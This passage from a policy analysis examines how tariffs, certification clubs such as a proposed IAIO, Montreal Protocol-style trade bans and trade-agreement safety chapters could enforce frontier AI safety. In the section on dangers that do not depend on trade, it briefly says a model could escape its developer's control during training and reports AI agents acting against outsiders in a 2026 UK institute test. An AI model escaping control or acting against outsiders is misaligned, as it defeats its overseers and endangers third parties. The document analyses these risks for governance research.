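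Governments can also interpret their promises narrowly. Malaysia agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, but its trade ministry says it never agreed to abolish its 6 per cent tax on digital services. Canada, by contrast, gave up its digital services tax without a deal. The text of a deal therefore doesn't reliably show how much a government has changed its policy.

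### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The plainest AI language is in the Technology Prosperity Deals, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea in 2025. These are memoranda, not trade treaties, in which the signatories only "intend" or "aim" to collaborate. The table compares the AI passages that Giardini reproduces.

| Subject | United Kingdom | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
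| AI rules | "Advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" | Promoting such frameworks and harmonising practices where applicable | "Championing" such frameworks and reducing "operational burdens" on technology companies |
| Work between AI institutes | Measurement, standards, the abilities of the most advanced models and exchanges of staff | Measurement, standards and understanding of advanced models | Measurement, standards and understanding of advanced models |
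| Purpose of that work | "Secure AI innovation" | AI innovation through a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem" | "Secure AI innovation" |
| Protection of technology | No specific commitment | Enforcing existing protections rigorously and strengthening them | Strengthening enforcement of protections for AI computing power |

The term "pro-innovation" is too vague to prohibit anything. The Bletchley Declaration also used it, and Britain could argue that hospitals adopt AI faster when an official has tested it. A British minister who proposed the example law would still have to explain to American officials why a partner in "pro-innovation" policy wanted to delay American products.

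The deals also keep some of the technical work that began at Bletchley. The British text goes furthest, with a plan to use both countries' expertise in evaluations "to enable adoption and advance our collective security". The Japanese and South Korean texts refer to "refocusing" the partnerships between the institutes, which suggests that the United States wanted the institutes to spend less effort on safety for its own sake. The British text refers only to "advancing" the partnership, perhaps because Britain had already turned its institute towards security.

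### Britain's AI bill and the timetable of the EU AI Act

Giardini writes that Britain "reportedly" delayed its promised AI law to align with the United States. This claim is a press account of ministers' motives, and no published deal contains a British promise to delay the law. The digital trade section of the general terms of Britain's tariff deal does not mention AI, and Britain kept its digital services tax.

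Ministers also had reasons to align with the United States besides avoiding a tariff. They wanted American companies to build data centres in Britain and to keep giving its institute access to their models. An unsettled dispute over AI companies' use of copyrighted work gave them a domestic reason to wait. American pressure probably contributed to the delay, but nobody has shown that tariffs decided it.

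The EU's case is better documented, though the documents point to a cause other than trade bargaining. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Press reports at the time also attributed the proposal to lobbying by technology companies and the US government.

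The US commerce secretary publicly called on the EU to roll back its digital rules in return for a "cool steel and aluminium deal". In its tariff deal, the EU had ruled out network usage fees (charges on companies that send a lot of internet traffic) and agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but it had not promised to roll back those rules. According to Giardini, the EU reportedly delayed fines on Google, Apple and Meta because of trade tensions, but it eventually imposed them.

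The proposed delay did not cover the AI Act's duties on frontier models, which are the part of EU law closest to the example law. Despite the pressure, the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, as planned.

### Tariff threats after the Supreme Court's ruling

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the emergency powers law behind many of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise the president to impose them. The ruling did not cancel the promises other countries had made to escape those tariffs, but it gave those countries less reason to keep them.

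The president still had other ways to raise tariffs. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the government can impose them after investigating foreign practices that it considers unfair. This is slower than an emergency order but suits a campaign against particular laws. Giardini notes that a trade investigation of Brazil already covered its digital policies in 2025, and that the US trade representative had reportedly signalled investigations of South Korea if the country went ahead with digital regulation.

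Canada's experience shows that even a free trade agreement gives limited protection. At the 1 July 2026 review of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, the United States refused to renew it "in its current form", according to the official statement in WTAQ's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal's 'shortcomings'* (Van Dyk, 2026) reported that the refusal triggered annual reviews. The agreement stays in force until 2036, but the United States now taxes about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50 per cent, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026).

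Each review gives the United States another chance to ask for changes to Canadian digital rules. The US trade representative said that the United States, Canada and Mexico might reach an interim deal at the G20 summit in December, but that technical talks might have to continue afterwards (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026).

### Pax Silica and the AI supply chain

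The United States has also built a partnership, Pax Silica, around the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Seven countries founded it on 12 December 2025 with a declaration reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group by then had 24 countries as well as the EU and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

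At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a statement on AI policy, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted AI ecosystems". This is milder than the description in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which calls the statement a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The signatories do not promise to repeal or avoid any law, so a government could sign the statement and still adopt the example law.

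A further declaration followed in San Francisco in November 2026. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Financial Times, counted nine governments. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported the published list, which has ten: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. These governments worry that hostile actors could gain military and intelligence advantages from key technologies, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (Jiji Press, 2026).

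The declaration covers a broad range of assets that need protecting, from software and technical knowledge to ports and power systems. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the declaration sets principles and working methods but includes no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export restrictions. The State Department also proposed five working groups, including one on policy frameworks that encourage innovation.

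Some EU members feared that the American rules were broad enough to affect Europe's freedom to regulate technology, although Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign the declaration within days. The fear is reasonable because a country that depends on American chips has a lot to lose from a quarrel over AI law, even if the declaration it signed is only about security.

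### AI in the talks between the United States and China

The United States and China discussed AI and tariffs at the same summits in 2026 but did not publicly link the two. In September, they agreed on the channel for AI incidents, planned an AI dialogue for November, extended their tariff truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

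The cuts mostly concern uncontroversial goods, such as farm products and holiday decorations. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that agriculture was easier to advance than AI and chip exports, and that early results could build trust. By that reasoning, negotiators have good reason to keep AI out of the tariff talks for now.

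After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The promise Bessent described concerns the use of weapons and would not require either country to test a commercial model.

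Export controls link AI and trade more directly. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. That could affect the Malaysian data centre in the running example. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The controls may slow development of such models, but they set no safety standard for either country's developers.

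### Whether trade pressure has ever raised safety standards

In the deals Giardini reproduces, no government promised to test frontier models, report AI incidents or pass a safety law in return for lower tariffs. The closest examples concern security. Japan and South Korea agreed to strengthen the protection of sensitive technology. The United Arab Emirates proposed a system that would let Pax Silica members verify where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Such a system could make it harder to train a dangerous model in secret, but an authorised user could still run an untested one.

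A government could use the same mechanism for safety, cutting tariffs for a partner that adopted the example law just as easily as for one that repealed a digital tax. But the country with the most leverage has used it mainly to loosen digital rules, and most countries that might want stricter rules import too little to make a similar threat. Promises made under pressure are also unreliable. A government that tested models only to avoid a tariff could run a weak test, much as Malaysia kept its digital tax by interpreting its promise narrowly.

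The restrictions on Anthropic's models suggest that access to American models could become a stronger incentive than tariffs. In June 2026 the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). If the United States made independent testing or secure storage of weights a condition of joining, governments that had ignored frontier AI safety would have a strong commercial reason to address it.

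## Making market access depend on AI safety certification

A country with a large market or a scarce technology can offer access to it in return for safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), published a few months before the Bletchley summit, applies this idea to frontier AI. Under its plan, an international body would certify countries that regulate frontier AI well enough, and certified countries would stop trading in AI with the others. Similar threats have helped to spread rules on chemicals and aviation. Frontier AI is harder to govern this way because a model can do harm without anyone selling it.

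### How certification would work

Under the example law, each importing country tests every frontier model itself. Under the certification plan, importing countries would rely on the developer's home regulator, and an international body would check that regulator. The plan has five steps:

1. Governments set up an International AI Organization (IAIO), which works out minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
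2. Each member writes the standards into its own law and enforces them against its own companies.
3. The IAIO audits countries, not companies. It certifies a country that has adopted the standards and has a regulator able to enforce them.
4. Members ban imports of AI products if any part of the AI supply chain runs through an uncertified country.
5. Members also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

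The standards could require a licence to train or release any model whose training uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Developers and large data centres would need licences too. A data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

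In the running example, Chile would check that the United States, where the company trains the model, and Malaysia, where it runs the model, both have certificates. Chile would not need a testing laboratory. If Malaysia could not afford its own inspectors, it could ask the IAIO to monitor companies there, though Malaysia would still impose any penalties.

Trager and colleagues chose to certify countries partly to protect developers' secrets. Foreign inspectors inside a frontier developer could learn its methods and take them home, whereas a domestic regulator acts as a "firewall". But Chile would then have to trust an American regulator's work, possibly without seeing the test results.

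In a stricter version of the plan, a country must adopt the trade bans to get its own certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because punishment also hurts the country imposing it and each would rather leave it to someone else. If every member's law already contained the bans, punishment would happen automatically unless governments acted to stop it. But Trager and colleagues warn that this version could collapse if a few key markets left.

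They also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have their own licensing and liability systems. That has not happened in the United States, where the federal government relies on a voluntary agreement with developers. An IAIO auditor would probably refuse to certify the United States today, and members would then have to ban the American models that many of their hospitals and companies use.

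### What a country loses by staying out

The United States would lose sales of AI services, and of other products that contain American models, in member countries. It would keep its large home market and its control over American chips.

Malaysia would be more vulnerable because its data centres need imported chips, and foreign customers would have less reason to use those centres if members refused AI services that ran there. Chile has no frontier developer that could lose sales, but members could refuse to supply it with models and chips. A Chilean company that built diagnostic software on an uncertified model would also lose its customers in member countries.

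Bans would also hurt the members that impose them. If the United States stayed out, a member's hospitals would have to give up American models, perhaps without an equally good replacement. Other countries may therefore doubt that members would carry out the threat, and a threat works only if others believe it. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that harsher trade punishments are usually harder to believe in. He also warns that other countries may see blunt trade restrictions as illegitimate and retaliate. The United States has used tariffs against much milder digital rules, so members should expect a response even if WTO law permitted their bans.

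### When a developer would rather comply

A calculation with invented figures shows why the size of the club matters. A developer in an uncertified country has sales of $20 billion a year. Serving its customers costs half of that, so each dollar of lost sales reduces its profit by 50 cents. Meeting the IAIO's standards would cost $3 billion a year in tests, security and delayed releases.

| Members' share of the developer's sales | Sales lost by staying out | Profit lost by staying out | Cheaper choice |
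|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion | $1 billion | Stay out |
| 30% | $6 billion | $3 billion | No difference |
| 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion | Comply |

The developer would rather comply once members account for 30 per cent of sales. A club with 25 per cent is too small, but it becomes large enough if a country with another 10 per cent joins. Each new member also makes staying out more costly for every other developer and its government. The club is hard to start because the first members lose access to products while putting little pressure on anyone.

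The developer cannot get a certificate by itself, because the IAIO certifies only countries. It would have to persuade its government to adopt the standards or move its training to a country that had already adopted them.

Stricter standards need a larger club. If the standards kept the developer's best model off the market for months, compliance might cost $8 billion a year, and members would have to account for 80 per cent of its sales to make compliance worthwhile. If the developer made half of its sales at home, a club without its home country could never reach that share. Barrett describes a similar problem with climate treaties, which must get countries to join, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Efforts to achieve one of these aims often make the others harder.

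Controlling the supply of chips could give a club much more power, enough to succeed with a fairly small market. Suppose that without new chips the developer would fall behind its rivals and lose 40 per cent of its sales worldwide, and with them $4 billion in profit. That is more than the $3 billion cost of complying, even if few of its customers lived in member countries. But the US government already decides who may buy the most advanced American chips, so a club without the United States would have much less of this power, especially over American developers.

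### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its trade rules, set out in *Article 4* (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members could exempt a country that had not joined if it followed the treaty's controls and supplied data to prove it. An AI club could offer a similar exemption to a government willing to regulate its developers but not to join a new international body.

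The treaty also gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. It limited each member's consumption, calculated as production plus imports minus exports. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that from 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Any CFCs a member sold to non-members therefore counted towards its own limit.

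India's decision to join the Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty's growing membership can change a government's calculation. India had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs, but it signed in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the phase-out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The treaty had 163 members by 1997, and every country has since ratified it. The level of ozone-depleting substances high above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

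Brack studied the treaty's trade rules and concluded that they significantly helped it attract members. Barrett goes further and says that the threat of restrictions was enough, so members never had to impose them. Countries believed the threat because a ban would benefit members by preventing CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

But other factors helped the trade ban considerably. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into a fund for developing countries' compliance costs by July 2007, and developing countries had an extra ten years to phase out the chemicals. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost.

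The AI plan is less demanding in one respect, since a developer could keep selling any model that met the standards. Yet a ban on American models would hurt members more than a ban on foreign CFCs, unless a certified developer offered something comparable. Payments might help persuade countries to join here too. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO or another body share safe AI technology with poorer countries, which would give a country like Chile a reason to join besides fear of losing access.

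The Montreal Protocol also shows a limit on how far a ban can reach through a supply chain. Members considered banning products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was "not feasible" (UNEP, *Decision V/17*). A laboratory can detect CFCs in a refrigerator, but it can learn little about how a circuit board was made by testing the finished product.

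Trager and colleagues also want to cover goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, which raises the same problem. A customs officer could check whether a medical scanner contains a frontier model but could not tell whether an uncertified model had designed a drug. Timber certification offers a partial solution, because auditors check each company that handles the wood on its way to the buyer. A similar system for AI would rely on companies' records of the models they used, and a company could easily leave one out. A ban on uncertified models and the products that contain them is more realistic.

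### Aviation audits and the money-laundering blacklist

Like the international body in the AI plan, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, judges countries. It audits governments' oversight of aviation safety and publishes the results. ICAO cannot close anyone's airspace, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related rules, so an airline that wants access to the largest markets needs a competent regulator at home.

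The audits can also lead to help. After the ICAO found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and the country resolved the problem. A small country that failed an AI audit might need similar help more than a threat.

Trager and colleagues support their case by noting that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments founded the ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Much of this improvement came from better aircraft, and the comparison starts decades before the current audits began. The figures are good evidence that international standards can coexist with a growing industry, but weaker evidence that the threat of closed airspace made flying safe.

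The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created to fight money laundering, lists countries with weak controls on a blacklist or a milder "grey" list. Banks elsewhere tend to be more cautious about business with listed countries, which makes it slower and more expensive. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

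That figure measures governments' compliance, not how much money criminals launder, which Trager and colleagues admit is hard to assess. The FATF therefore also judges countries on 11 practical outcomes. An AI auditor would need to do the same, because a country could copy the IAIO's standards into law and then give its regulator too few staff to enforce them.

AI auditors would also have less reliable tests to work with. The UK institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). A certificate could show that a country's regulator followed the agreed procedure, but not that every model it approved was safe.

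Broader evidence supports attaching trade penalties to treaties. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with enforcement through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. But governments may accept such penalties mainly when they already expect to comply.

### Dangers that do not depend on trade

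An import ban affects a company when it wants to sell something, but a model can become dangerous long before that. For example, it might escape its developer's control during training, before any foreign government could refuse it.

The gap is larger when a company keeps its strongest models for itself. A ban on selling a model doesn't affect a company that has already decided not to sell it, and the company can still use the model to write software or do research.

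Withholding a dangerous model from release protects the public from some kinds of misuse. But the model could still act against outsiders during a test, as AI agents did at the UK institute in 2026.

Anyone who steals an AI system bypasses trade rules. Trager and colleagues think determined governments, and perhaps others, can steal these systems. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many groups that could never build a frontier model could use a stolen copy.

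If a developer in an uncertified country publishes a model's weights, people in member countries can download them without buying anything. Members could punish the developer by blocking its paid services, but they could not recall the copies. A developer with no paid services abroad would lose very little.

Another gap is that the plan covers only civilian AI, partly because Trager and colleagues expected progress on military AI to be slower. A country could therefore keep its certificate while its army trained a dangerous model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that national AI laws also frequently exempt defence and national security, as the EU's AI Act does for systems intended exclusively for those purposes.

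### Controls on chips and on a company's whole conduct

Defenders of the plan can answer some of these objections, because a trade penalty can enforce duties that cover more than traded goods. The Montreal Protocol controlled the production of CFCs, including those that were never exported, and used trade bans to bring governments into the treaty. The IAIO could likewise refuse to certify a country that tested models before sale but ignored training. If the United States let companies train models for internal use without a licence, all American AI exports could lose access to member markets.

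Chip controls take effect earlier still. A developer needs a very large number of chips to train a frontier model, and chips are physical objects that a government can count and a supplier can withhold. Trager and colleagues suggest registering who owns specialised AI chips and requiring licensed data centres to refuse unlicensed training projects. These controls could apply even to models that their developers never intended to sell.

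An uncertified country denied new chips would still have its existing ones, and better algorithms could let it do more with them. Trager and colleagues were unsure how far future advances would depend on the newest chips. Withholding chips would also do little about a stolen or published model that runs on modest hardware.

Chip controls also need regular updates. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, makes decisions by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that critics accuse Russia of using this rule to block updates to the control lists. The Montreal Protocol is a better model because its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The change binds all members six months later, although a 1997 OECD study found that in practice they had always decided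 by consensus.

Market access could also depend on how a company operates as a whole. Chile, for example, could require any company that sells AI there to protect the weights of all its models and assess the risks of those it uses internally. Scholefield and colleagues describe audits that could check compliance, covering a developer's security, its emergency plans and whether its staff take safety seriously. Inspectors at nuclear plants already interview employees to assess their attitudes to safety. Under such a rule, a developer with $20 billion in sales would risk losing some of them if it handled an unreleased model recklessly.

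This gives a government influence over internal models only while the company needs customers in that government's country. It also requires inspections that Chile could not carry out in Texas without American help. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring foreign companies as a condition of trade would be controversial and could make the IAIO's certificate less attractive. Ordinary audits might also miss a training project that a government wanted to hide. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme that breached a treaty until defectors exposed it, though that treaty had no inspections.

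Scholefield and colleagues propose a more direct approach through a treaty that would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The institutes could act during training, whether or not the developer planned to sell the model. The United States and China would have to accept foreign involvement in decisions about their most valuable technology, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

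## Putting binding AI safety commitments into a trade agreement

A safety chapter in a trade agreement would commit a government to the example law, which is otherwise optional. No trade agreement in force is known to contain such a chapter, although lawyers and economists have proposed parts of one. Governments already use labour chapters in trade agreements to raise domestic standards. The record of those chapters suggests that a duty to test models before sale could work if the agreement had a faster, more targeted remedy than ordinary retaliation. A duty to stop training a dangerous model would almost certainly fail in a trade agreement.

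### The case for trade agreements

In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, Kushe and Mugdha (2025) call on governments to use free trade agreements (FTAs) as "laboratories of AI governance". The two lawyers think a global AI treaty is improbable because the United States, the EU and China have such different ideas about regulation. Bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO have published AI principles, but nobody can enforce them or bring a dispute over them. FTAs have a dispute procedure, and two governments can conclude an FTA without waiting for the rest of the world.

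The main proposal is for each free trade agreement to create a standing Committee on AI and Digital Trust. The committee would update technical annexes, interpret the treaty's AI provisions and carry out joint audits where necessary. Terms such as "foundational model" would be defined in an annex, so that governments could revise them without reopening the treaty. Each "shall endeavour" clause on AI would come with a timetable for making it binding. Governments would also have to tell each other about AI safety incidents and model failures that could cross borders.

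The AI articles in today's trade agreements mostly promise cooperation, and the proposal would fill several gaps in them. But it does not require models to be tested before release, and much of it concerns access to data, chips and computing power. On source code, Kushe and Mugdha would confirm that a government may demand information about a system's energy use, security and resilience, but the example law requires far more.

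In *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, three economists at the UN commission ESCAP, give a more practical reason for using trade agreements. They consider the WTO the logical forum but say its slow progress has sent governments elsewhere. They acknowledge that the AI provisions agreed so far are narrow and hard to enforce, and that few countries take part. They counted 16 agreements with AI provisions in January 2025. Of these, 14 came from the Asia-Pacific region, and the poorest countries were almost entirely absent. Many developing countries lack the expertise to negotiate such rules, let alone run a testing laboratory.

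*Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023), published in the month of the Bletchley summit, contains the most detailed list of possible commitments. It proposes that the G7 and standards bodies work out the content and that trade agreements make it binding. Governments could, for example, write the G7's code of conduct for AI developers into an FTA. They could recognise each other's AI audits, after agreeing who qualifies as an auditor and what counts as an audit report. They could also promise to base their AI rules on international standards, including for AI sold as a service, which the TBT Agreement does not cover.

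Meltzer also borrows an idea from the WTO's agreement on food safety. Governments would promise to base AI regulation on a risk assessment but could still decide how much risk to accept. This would encourage better evidence, but it would bind only governments that regulate. The United States could challenge a Chilean testing law as poorly supported, much as it challenged Mexico's corn measures, but Chile could not use the same clause to complain that the United States had no testing law at all. To raise safety standards, a chapter would also need a duty to regulate.

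IBM and Google's charitable arm helped to fund the Brookings programme that published the paper, though Brookings says the conclusions are solely the author's.

### Objections to trade as the venue

A trade ministry's main job is to open foreign markets for its country's exporters. If it also negotiates AI safety, it may give up the power to test AI models in return for a larger beef quota. The Financial Times' *Why AI and data might not belong in trade deals* (2023) describes the EU's long-held position that privacy is a fundamental right and that governments should not bargain away their ability to regulate it. The same argument applies to the power to inspect a dangerous model.

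Supporters of digital trade rules think this worry has gone too far. *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, published by AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, criticises the Biden administration's trade representative for later citing AI to defend the American withdrawal from talks on such rules. At first she had spoken only vaguely of a need for "policy space". The criticism is fair for subjects like electronic invoices, which have little to do with AI safety. It is less convincing for source code, where a trade promise can directly limit what an inspector may see.

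In *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) finds that the agreement's digital trade chapter narrows India's oversight of AI. Four months earlier, Kushe had argued for FTAs as laboratories. According to Kushe, the chapter bans demands for source code as a condition of sale, including the code inside products such as medical devices. Indian authorities may obtain code for an investigation, inspection or examination, but Kushe finds no clear power to test high-risk systems before they go on sale.

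An Indian regulator could argue that an "examination" may take place before a sale, so the text may be less restrictive than Kushe fears. Still, the negotiators placed a new limit on inspectors, and Kushe reports no new safety duty to balance it. India's agreement with Britain is more helpful to regulators because it mentions "algorithmic accountability" and exempts documents that describe an algorithm from the ban.

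The two Indian agreements also illustrate fragmentation. If governments write AI rules one bilateral deal at a time, a regulator may have different powers over a British model and a French one. Kushe and Mugdha hope that successful experiments will eventually form the basis of a multilateral framework. That is plausible, because Khorana and Mahate found that most countries adopt templates written by a few others. For the same reason, Chile would probably sign a safety chapter designed by others.

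Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct. Governments usually negotiate trade agreements in confidence, so AI researchers may first see a clause when it is too late to change it. Morita-Jaeger and colleagues want discussions of digital trade to include people from outside the usual policy circles. For a safety chapter, governments could do this quite easily by publishing the draft, since it would contain no tariff offers to hide.

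Trade treaties are also slow to change, and Morita-Jaeger and colleagues note that AI systems can become outdated within months. The India–EU agreement provides for a review after five years, which is longer than the time since the Bletchley summit. A standing committee with power over annexes is the best answer to this objection, provided national parliaments accept it.

The hardest gap to fill is between the United States and China, which have no free trade agreement. Meltzer recommends working through FTAs and forums such as the G7, to which China does not belong, and leaves China's role outside the paper's scope. A safety chapter in a trade agreement between Chile and the United States would cover the American model in the running example, but not a Chinese model used by a rival hospital. It also would not address the fear in the United States and China of falling behind if they slowed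 down to test their models.

### How labour and environment duties have fared

Labour chapters are the closest precedent for a safety chapter, because they too concern how a government regulates companies at home. The United States brought its first case under a labour chapter against Guatemala. Both belong to CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement with the Dominican Republic and four other Central American countries.

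Under the clause at issue, the complainant must prove that the accused government failed to enforce its own labour laws effectively, that the failure was "sustained or recurring", and that it affected trade between the member countries. The United States proved that Guatemala had failed to enforce its laws by not making employers obey court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers, according to the conclusions quoted in *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017). The United States lost because it had not shown that these failures as a group affected trade. One failure did affect trade, but a single failure was not a sustained or recurring course of conduct.

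*In the Matter of Guatemala* (CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel, 2017) treats a failure to enforce labor law as affecting trade if it gave "some competitive advantage" to an employer that exported or competed with imports. The complainant did not need the employer's accounts or a precise figure to show this, but some failures might be too brief or too small to matter. The panel also gave little weight to several statements from anonymous workers, three of which had identical key paragraphs.

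If an AI chapter copied this clause, a complainant might find the trade test easier to meet, because a developer that skips a safety test can gain a clear competitive advantage by releasing its model weeks before its foreign rivals. Proving a recurring failure would be harder, because a developer releases only a few frontier models a year. Employees who reported a skipped test might want to stay anonymous, as the Guatemalan workers did. A country with no AI law could not breach the clause, since it only requires governments to enforce the laws they have.

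The case also took nine years from the unions' first complaint to the final report, according to *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights* by ILRF, an American labour rights group. Critics blamed the choice of panellists too. ILRF's *Labor Experts Censure "Wrong Turn" in CAFTA Arbitration Decision* notes that two of the three were prominent trade lawyers with no labour expertise. An AI case would need panellists who could judge whether an evaluation was any good.

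The EU did better against South Korea with a weaker remedy. In their agreement, both sides "commit to respecting, promoting and realising" basic labour rights, including freedom of association. IISD's *The "trade-related" conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021) reports that in January 2021 a panel of experts found South Korea in breach. South Korea had argued that the EU needed to show a link to trade, but the panel disagreed because the commitment was not limited to trade-related labour issues. The panel did not find a breach of a softer promise to make continued efforts to ratify international labour conventions.

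The panel could only make recommendations, and South Korea faced no tariff if it ignored them. *The EU-Korea FTA Labor Dispute*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, considers this a drawback of the European model. In ETUC's *Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations*, European trade unions welcomed the ruling but said that sanctions would have spared them a ten-year struggle.

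Even so, South Korea ratified three International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions and amended its trade union law. *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* attributes these changes to the case. The South Korean president had already promised to ratify the conventions, so the EU was pushing a government that partly agreed with it. A panel would probably have less influence on a government that opposed AI testing on principle.

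The panel could also use the ILO's rules and decades of its decisions to work out what freedom of association required. An AI panel could not do the same because, as Khorana and Mahate point out, AI has no comparable global framework. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not tests of frontier models. Negotiators would have to write their own standards or refer to methods developed by the international network of AI institutes.

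The United States tried to avoid the problems of the Guatemala case when it negotiated the USMCA. A USMCA panel must presume that a labour failure affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. The agreement also has a complaints system for individual factories, the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism. *The Panel Report Under the EU-Korea Trade Agreement Concerning Labor Practices* (LeClercq, 2021) describes the USMCA's labour mechanisms as innovative.

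Under this mechanism, the United States can complain that a particular Mexican factory denies its workers the right to organise. If the complaint succeeds, the United States can withdraw tariff benefits from that factory's goods. The first case, in 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, where workers elected an independent union the following year. By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times and settled most cases without a panel. Mexico can bring complaints about American workplaces only in much narrower circumstances.

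An environmental rule in the US–Peru trade agreement works in a similar way. The United States can ask Peru to check whether particular timber shipments are legal. In 2017, it blocked imports from one Peruvian exporter after such a check found illegal wood.

These targeted penalties are the most useful model for AI. If an American software company skipped a test, Chile could suspend sales of that company's models instead of taxing American wine. The company would then have a direct reason to comply, but only if it wanted Chilean customers.

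### A draft safety chapter

A short draft makes it possible to test the idea:

> 1. Each party shall forbid the sale of a frontier model until a public body has evaluated it.
> 2. Each party shall accept an evaluation by another party's AI institute if it followed the methods in Annex A.
> 3. Each party shall notify the others within 72 hours of learning of a serious incident involving a frontier model in its territory.
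> 4. Each party shall apply stricter rules to any model that reaches a capability threshold in Annex B.
> 5. If a model reaches the highest threshold while being trained in a party's territory, that party shall halt the training until the parties agree that it can safely resume.

The draft requires members to have a testing law. It leaves out the example law's requirement for access to code and weights because many likely members have promised in other agreements not to require source code. A member could still require more access if its other treaties allowed it.

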